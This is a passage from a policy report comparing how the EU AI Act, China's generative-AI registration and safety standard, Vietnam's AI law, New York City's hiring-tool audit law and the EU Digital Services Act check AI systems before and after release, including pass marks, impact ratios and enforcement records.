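The Act is only partly in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products. The omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment, but they have little practical effect until the requirements that providers must assess their systems against begin to apply.

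The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and late preparations in the member states, including those for national authorities and conformity assessment. It sets no deadline for finishing the standards, stating only that the Commission should make sure supporting measures are ready in time.

The number of notified bodies designated for AI is harder to establish. The Commission must keep a public list of them, but the regulation gives no figure. Its transitional rules suggest that lawmakers expected a shortage. Bodies that already assess medical devices and other Section A products may also assess the AI in them, provided that someone has checked their independence and AI expertise. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Where the product law allows it, they can submit a single application for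 designation under both laws.

Both delays could affect biometric providers. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, these providers will have to use a notified body rather than assess their own systems, and there may be few notified bodies to choose from. A national authority can temporarily allow a particular system onto the market, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

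Many existing systems will not be assessed for some time, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully launches its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without any assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The exemption spares companies from revisiting old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the starting date.

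### The case against self-assessment, and the replies

The Act arguably reserves outside checks for the wrong systems, because self-assessment is least reassuring when the people at risk cannot notice a failure or go elsewhere. A safety component in a lift will usually get an outside check, but software that helps decide an asylum claim will not. The lift's owner has good reason to want it safe, and an accident would be easy to see. Asylum seekers do not choose the software, may never learn how it affected their case, and can lose a great deal if it is wrong.

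Defenders of the Act can argue that outside assessments take time and money, which burdens small companies most. The Act requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens, particularly for small firms, and the omnibus lets small and somewhat larger firms submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The burden on companies is a reasonable argument against sending every minor school or office tool to a notified body. The argument is weaker for asylum and policing tools, because the customer is a government that can cover the cost of an assessment in the price it pays.

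The shortage of assessors is a better argument. The original Act's preamble gives product certifiers' limited experience with AI as a reason to restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Cihon and colleagues had warned about the same weakness when the Commission first proposed using notified bodies. Making everyone queue for a few inexperienced assessors could delay useful products and still produce poor certificates. The EU has already had trouble with a shortage of notified bodies for medical devices.

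Under the Act, the Commission can extend the notified body procedure to any of the other seven headings in Annex III without new legislation, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It has to consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could hold back an extension, but companies have little reason to train AI assessors while the law gives them so few systems to assess. Adopting an extension that takes effect several years later would give them a reason to invest. Asylum and policing systems would be sensible candidates, and public authorities could assess them, as they already can for biometrics.

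The other main reply is that authorities can catch bad systems after release. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, question staff, demand access to a system and appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. National market surveillance authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, can also investigate providers, order systems off the market and impose fines, so a company takes a risk if it signs a false declaration.

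These powers help only if an authority has a reason to investigate. A crash or a death will attract attention, but a hiring tool that gives one group slightly lower scores may produce no complaint. The Future of Life Institute's overview of national preparations notes that appointing the authorities was one of the first tasks for member states, yet the omnibus listed their late appointment among the reasons for postponing the rules. Market surveillance can make up for light checks before sale if the authorities have enough staff to inspect systems without waiting for complaints. Until they do, the critics have the stronger case about uses where victims are least likely to discover the harm.

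### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the law presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator or obtain a certificate.

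The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to internal testing. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories report the results to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

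## State approval of AI in China and Vietnam

In China, companies must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and the regulator can reject it. The EU doesn't require approval before a chatbot's release, and it lets most companies assess their own high-risk systems. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires a certificate for a short list of high-risk systems. The Vietnamese government decides which systems are on the list and who may certify them, but a separate body does the assessment. In that respect, the law resembles the EU's notified body procedure more than China's registration.

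### Which Chinese services have to register

China's main rules for generative AI services are the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures govern these services directly, while technical documents provide the practical detail. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. This condition could cover almost any service with a large audience, and it clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot.

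A company that builds or uses generative AI without offering it to the public does not have to register. This exempts a bank that gives its staff an internal assistant, and a laboratory that trains a very capable model but does not release it. The CV-screening tool would probably be exempt too, since it sends scores to recruiters and generates nothing for the public. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter procedure at one of the CAC's local offices.

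By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services, and its local offices had recorded another 159 apps built on registered models. That is about 18 full registrations a month since the Measures took effect, so the system can handle a fair number of applicants. The count includes only approved services, so it doesn't show how many the CAC refused or how long the others waited.

### Who runs the tests

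The company does most of the testing. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document in the AGORA collection of AI policies, addresses providers that carry out their own safety assessments. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard built on that document, took effect in November 2025. It applies to providers and is also a reference for authorities and outside evaluators.

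The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", so it is not binding in itself. However, the standard's introduction describes it as support for registration and testing, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know which tests are workable, but they also had an interest in pass marks they could reach.

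The CAC also checks models itself rather than relying entirely on the company's figures. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials in its local offices were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company said that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

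### The pass marks

The standard has three tests of a model's answers, each with its own bank of questions:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
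| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model has to pass all three. The company must update the questions at least once a month, and they must cover every language and type of content the service offers.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Human checkers review 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 62, so 93.8% are clean. Software checks its 1,000 answers and flags 85, so 91.5% are clean. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 it should answer (6%). It fails because the limit for refusing questions it should answer is 15 (5%).

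The company then loosens the filter. The chatbot now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also lets more bad requests through, refusing only 283 when it needed to refuse 285, so it fails again. The company can't pass just by making the model more or less cautious overall, because the model has to tell the two kinds of question apart. This requirement is sensible, because a chatbot could pass a test that only counted bad answers by refusing everything.

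A chatbot can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass the first test, and there is no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about discrimination against women or men, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The chatbot could give bad answers to all 25 and still pass if it gave no more than 75 bad answers to the other questions.

The company also writes the questions. The standard requires at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, which accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870, and it can make any of the 2,000 easy. It can also get a high score by luck. A chatbot that refuses 93% of bad requests on average has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. If the company drew five samples and reported the best, the chance would rise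 to around 40%. The CAC therefore has good reason to ask its own questions.

Other checks cover the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, human checkers examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

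### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, mainly matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

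Much of this would be uncontroversial in other countries, such as barring chatbots from insulting people because of their ethnicity or publishing their medical records. The discrimination tests cover discriminatory content but not unequal decisions, so they could catch a chatbot that calls older people bad workers but not one that quietly gives older applicants lower scores.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or escaping human control. A question about weapons could still fall under terrorism or content that other laws prohibit. However, the tests score individual answers and do not measure how much a determined expert could achieve with the model. They also do not test it as an agent with tools and a long task.

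Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also recommend that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China.

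On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The current standard already requires some work after release, such as monitoring the service and repeating an in-house assessment after important updates. Life-cycle standards would be a larger change if they also covered models that a company uses only internally.

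### Approval as control over speech

The official case for the Chinese standard is that generative AI has spread quickly and, though convenient, has created new security risks that call for a common baseline. Checking a chatbot before release has an advantage, because a chatbot can reach millions of people within days, before a regulator that waits for complaints can act.

The same check lets the government control what chatbots say about it. "Harming the national image" could describe an accurate answer about a famine, a massacre or a corrupt official. A company cannot avoid this by making its chatbot decline all political questions, because the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot has to discuss these subjects in a way the checkers accept. The limits on training data apply earlier and can keep unwelcome material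 out of the model.

Vague criteria make this worse. If a company does not know why it failed, it is safer to censor more than the rules require, at least up to the 5% limit on refusals. Appealing to published criteria would help less than usual, because officials can reasonably disagree about what harms the national image.

The political tests also don't show that the CAC enforces the rest of the standard equally well. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. For instance, the final version calls for companies to get people's consent before training on their personal information, which is much harder to check across billions of web pages than a chatbot's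 answers about Xi.

### Which Vietnamese systems need a certificate

Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) describes Vietnam as the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has three risk tiers. High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or public interests. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

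In Vietnam, providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launching a system in the top two tiers. The notification does not require the ministry's approval. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the provider declares the information itself, and the ministry's portal automatically issues an identification code.

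High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. Under Article 13, a "registered or recognized" assessment body must assess any system on a list of those that need certification. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Nobody may use a high-risk system without a satisfactory result, and a significant change to the system triggers a new assessment.

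The law leaves the list to the prime minister. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reported that lawmakers avoided fixed lists in the law itself to keep it from becoming obsolete. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names 46 systems and gives the route for each. Only a handful need certification, most of them in ethnic and religious affairs. Some examples:

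| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Makes final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies | Certification |
| Stops someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud, with no independent check first | Certification |
| Classifies people by ethnicity or religion for administrative measures | Certification |
| Identifies people on a large scale for public-interest civil cases | Certification |
| Grades pupils, with official effect | Self-assessment allowed |
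| Approves large loans without a credit officer | Self-assessment allowed |
| Drives vehicles without continuous human supervision | Self-assessment allowed |
| Clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval | Self-assessment allowed |

All 31 transport systems on the list qualify for self-assessment, including several whose failure could kill hundreds of people. An airline's supplier may still be supervised, because ministries can set further safety rules for their own sectors and aviation equipment may need separate approval. The choice of which systems need certification seems to reflect concern about governments making automatic decisions over people's rights more than the number of lives at stake.

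Vietnam's list of high-risk systems covers six sectors, but employment is not one of them, so a CV-screening tool that is high-risk in the EU would not be in Vietnam. Only listed systems carry the heavier duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The tool's provider would have to explain it if the authorities suspected a violation or harm to someone's rights, but would not have to publish an audit. The law encourages developers of low-risk systems to publish basic information but does not require it. Supervision of medium-risk systems can include sample tests or assessment by an independent organisation.

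Even within the six sectors, a system often counts as high-risk only if no human reviews its output. A bank can avoid this classification for its lending system by having a credit officer approve each loan. This fits the government's reasoning, as the science and technology minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, argued that AI is a support tool and that humans must remain responsible for critical social matters, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. But an officer with two minutes for each application may accept whatever the system recommends, and the bank would then have avoided the assessment without giving borrowers much protection.

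### Who may certify, and when

Vietnam's law allows bodies other than government agencies to certify AI systems. These bodies must be independent and technically competent, and state authorities must supervise them periodically. Small companies and start-ups can get help with the cost. If a certified system later causes damage, the organisation using it must normally compensate the victim even if everybody followed the rules. A Vietnamese certificate therefore does not provide the protection from liability that Scherer proposed as the main reward for certification in the United States.

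Vietnam's Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, sets out the procedure. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), the provider classifies the system, prepares technical documents, arranges the assessment, publishes the results on the ministry's portal, and then monitors the system in use. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* reports that the February draft provided for both technical tests and an examination of the documents.

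It is less clear how much assessors in Vietnam will see. Providers generally don't have to include source code, model parameters or raw training data in their classification documents. Vietnamese law also protects source code and detailed algorithms when providers explain a system to the authorities, although inspectors can demand training data when they investigate an incident or a violation. If certifiers receive only the classification documents, they could struggle to find faults that the provider missed.

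Vietnam wrote its rules quickly. Parliament passed the law in December 2025. The government opened consultation on the decree and the list in February and had issued both by the end of June.

Vietnam has been slow to set up the institutions its AI law relies on. In May 2026, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems and advised providers to be careful about launching high-risk systems. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not launched and that guidance on assessment methods was still pending. The government may have fixed some of these problems since, but a provider that needs a certificate depends on the licensed assessors, the portal and the guidance all being in place. The EU postponed its high-risk rules over similar problems, whereas Vietnam kept its law in force and gave companies time to comply.

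In Vietnam, systems already running when the list took effect on 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to get a certificate, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems launched in the six months after the list took effect also have until 1 March 2027. For now, therefore, the check that is meant to come before release mostly happens afterwards. For example, a provincial government could start using software in January 2027 that automatically stops benefit payments, and run it for weeks without a certificate. The authorities can suspend a system during this period if they find it could cause serious damage.

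Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* presents self-assessment and later inspection as a way to balance control with innovation. Vietnam, like the EU, has few AI assessors and so has reason to avoid a queue for certificates. But under this approach, most of the protection will depend on inspectors, who need much the same scarce expertise as certifiers.

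The political risk also differs from China's. Vietnam's strictest certification route applies largely to software that the state would use on ethnic and religious groups, and its certification list does not target chatbots' opinions. An outside check on that software is welcome, but the state recognises and supervises the certifiers, who may hesitate to fail a ministry's project. The law also excludes AI used exclusively for defence or security, so software that sorts people by religion needs a certificate if officials use it for ordinary administration, but not if a security agency uses it solely for security work.

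## Published audits in New York City and under Europe's platform law

China and Vietnam require prior approval for some AI systems. New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rely on published audits instead. These laws resemble the low-risk half of the tiered design, but they cover hiring tools, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the largest platforms in Europe. Their record is therefore evidence about published audits in general, in settings with higher stakes than the design intends for them.

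### Which hiring tools New York covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. A summary of the results must also be public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

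The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The rules define that phrase narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

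If a CV-screening tool decides which applications a recruiter sees, the employer is rejecting the rest on the tool's score alone, so the law applies. If the recruiter instead reads every CV and combines the score with marks for experience and references, the weights matter. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but probably doesn't if the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, even though the software is the same.

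DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's question-and-answer document, narrows the law's scope further. Employers don't need an audit to use software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. For most employers, the law also covers only jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to a city office.

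The duty falls on the employer, not the company that made the tool. Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024) that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit and share it with its customers.

### How the impact ratio works

DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor must be impartial, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has biased audits in other industries.

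The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women, because a tool can select women and Asian applicants at reasonable rates overall and still reject most Asian women.

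American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 can post the figure and keep using the tool, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but DCWP does not enforce it and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

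The ratio is easy to misread when groups are small. If the tool had put forward 3 of 10 Black applicants and 5 of 10 white applicants, the ratio would also be 0.6, but an even-handed tool would produce a gap of two or more about half the time by chance. With groups of 100, a gap of 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The published summary gives the number of applicants, so readers can allow for this, but the city sets no test of statistical significance.

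If a tool scores people but does not select them, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss differences among the highest scorers, where they matter most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate, but the required calculation would not show it.

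An audit can also use data from outside the employer that posts it. Auditors normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants, and several employers may pool their records. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records to the pool, but the other employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. A bank could therefore post an audit that mostly describes how the tool treated applicants for nursing jobs. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where that data came from.

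The auditor leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, but the summary must give their number. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required audit does not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and therefore treats the law as an example of wider problems with AI audits.

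### What applicants get to see

Before using a tool, an employer must post the date of the latest audit, an explanation of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio. It must also state when it began using the tool. The employer must post this information in the jobs section of its website, or behind a clearly labelled link, and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool. There is no central register, so comparing employers means searching their websites one by one.

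At least ten business days before using a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to offer one. Someone who finds a ratio of 0.6 for their group may have to either apply anyway or look for another job.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

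In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

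| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No city jobs advertised at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The figures can't show whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons. It may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the tool doesn't influence its decisions enough for the law to cover it. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and not published it.

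Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they cannot tell who had to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but applicants cannot check, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

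The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants afterwards. They also searched early, when employers were still getting used to the law. Even a perfect sample taken ten years later would not solve the underlying problem, because the missing information is inside the companies.

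The audits that the researchers found had surprisingly good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

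Selective publication could mislead readers. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 20 employers with good results publish, but only one of those with bad results does, the public will see 21 audits, 20 of them with good results. Readers would conclude that about 95% of tools pass the four-fifths rule, when the true figure is 50%.

Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wants to sue, or for the federal agency that handles employment discrimination. An employer that hid one tool's audit for a whole year would owe at most $547,500, at $1,500 a day, and a large discrimination case can cost far more. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New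 York, and it did not reply when they asked.

### How the city enforced the law

Employers face a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counting separately. These fines could matter to a small firm, but only if the city finds the violation. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints.

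The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary on the blog of a consultancy that sells bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received two complaints in the whole period.

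Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers behave well, because most calls are misrouted and few applicants know that software rejected them.

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The gap is more worrying because all 32 companies had at least tried to comply and had published audits that anyone could read. We can learn much less from these reviews about companies that had published nothing.

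Wright and colleagues had argued that the law gives DCWP no power to go looking for violations. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP does have that power, and the law's enforcement section does not require a complaint first. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and more use of the city's technology office. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it gets so few complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had listed. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

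This may be changing under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But Levine may have more faith in enforcing the law than in disclosure, the idea behind it. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine discussed companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, rejected more disclosure as the answer to large imbalances of power, and argued for clear limits on what companies may do.

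The audit duty has not changed much. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' duties. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend enforcement. Neither measure would settle which employers need an audit.

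### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids that problem because the European Commission decides which services are "very large" and names them publicly. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Anyone can therefore see which companies must be audited and recognize a missing audit as a breach.

Article 37 requires each of these platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines how well the service has met its duties under the Act and any commitments the company has made under the Act's codes of conduct. The duties include handling reports of illegal content, explaining decisions to users, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include risks to elections and to children. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and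 answer the auditor's questions, which goes well beyond anything in the New York law.

The company chooses the auditor, and no authority has to approve the choice. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, Article 37 bans fees that depend on the outcome, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and excludes firms that have recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* notes that the platforms themselves must verify that their auditor is capable and independent.

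The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". In the last two cases, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem.

The company sends the audit and its response to the Commission and the national regulator, and must publish both within three months of receiving the audit. It publishes its own assessment of its systemic risks at the same time. The public version can omit confidential information and details that would create security problems, but the company sends the authorities the complete text with its reasons for the cuts.

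The European Commission describes the audits as an important supervisory tool whose findings can inform regulators. New York's audits, by contrast, are intended mainly for applicants. Few people will read a long audit before opening a social media app, so it makes sense to write for regulators, researchers and journalists who can use the findings.

### What the platform audits found

The first audits appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Auditors assessed the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Eighteen of the 19 received a negative result, according to *From regulation to reality*, a Compact article by staff of the audit firm KPMG.

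The overall results show that auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them, but give little indication of how serious the failures were. Compact counts both "adverse" and "qualified" opinions as negative. In accounting, an adverse opinion means that the problems are widespread, whereas a qualified opinion means that things are in order except for stated problems. A clean result is also unlikely because there are so many obligations. A platform with a 99% chance of satisfying the auditor on each of 178 separate obligations would have only about a one in six chance of satisfying the auditor on all of them. The findings on each obligation are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

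Companies published a second full round of audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late November 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* covers 21 platforms and two search engines, and finds that content moderation duties drew the most negative audit opinions. The count is useful, though KPMG works in the audit market it describes.

Researchers disagree about how much the audits add. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* calls the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that outside checks were needed because people had often questioned whether the platforms' own transparency data was reliable and complete. On that view, even an imperfect audit is better than relying on the companies' own reports.

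DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is more critical, but it considers it useful that platforms disclose the benchmarks they set for their own compliance. These benchmarks help readers judge an audit, but they also show why comparing audits is risky. The Act often uses general terms, such as a duty to act on a report of illegal content in a "timely" manner. If one platform takes that to mean within a day and another within a week, both can get a positive opinion for very different performance. The stricter platform could even get a worse opinion than its rival if it acted faster but missed its own one-day target.

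Systemic risks are harder to audit in depth. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform wrote a risk assessment, consulted experts and carried out the measures it promised. Establishing whether the recommendation algorithm harms teenagers and whether the measures have helped is much harder. An auditor that checks only whether the platform took the required steps can do its work properly without giving the public any information about whether the algorithm is harmful or the measures work.

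FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), gave relatively critical opinions, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO rather than work on carrying out the recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and BDO may be just as strict. But Article 37 lets a company dismiss a critical auditor and choose another, and other auditors will have noticed that X replaced FTI after critical opinions.

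### Enforcement compared

Both laws require a yearly audit by a firm that the audited side selects and pays. They differ much more in what happens around the audit:

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes an audit? | Each employer works it out for itself | Services that the Commission has named |
| Who decides whether the result is acceptable? | Nobody | The auditor gives an opinion, and the Commission can find a breach |
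| What is public? | Summary figures on the employer's website | The audit and the company's response, with some redactions |
| What must follow a bad result? | Nothing under this law | A written response within a month |
| Highest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Under the European law, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a year of daily fines for one hiring tool in New York would total about half a million dollars. The Commission can also fine a platform for a failure that the audit reveals, whereas DCWP can penalize an employer only for not having an audit, not posting it or not giving notice.

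However, a negative audit does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission must investigate and reach its own conclusion, and it may open its investigation before the auditor reports, as it did with X. If the Commission ignores the audits, platforms will have little reason to worry about them. DSA Observatory uses the X case to question how seriously the Commission takes the audits when it enforces the rules on systemic risk.

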